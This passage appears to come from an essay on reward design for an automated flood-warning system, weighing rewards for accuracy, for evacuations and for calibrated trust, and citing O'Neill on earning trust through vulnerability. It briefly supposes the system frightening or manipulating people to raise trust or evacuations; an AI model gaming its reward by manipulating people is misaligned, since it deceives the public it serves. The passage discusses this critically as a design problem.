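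The most convincing reply, I think, is that being believed when one tells the truth has a value of its own. A flood-warning system that is right 95 per cent of the time saves few people if most of them ignore it, and a reward for accuracy alone doesn't encourage it to show people that it is accurate. Rewarding evacuations instead would encourage the system to frighten people. A reward for W with a small calibration penalty avoids both problems, provided that limits on the system's methods stop it from using manipulation to close the gap between trust and accuracy.

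O'Neill suggests an honest way to close the gap. She trusts the shop where she buys her socks because it makes itself vulnerable to her by taking them back without asking questions. The agency that runs the flood warnings could promise to compensate every household that it told to leave when no flood came. If one warning in twenty were false, it would pay a tenth as often as an agency whose warnings were wrong half the time.
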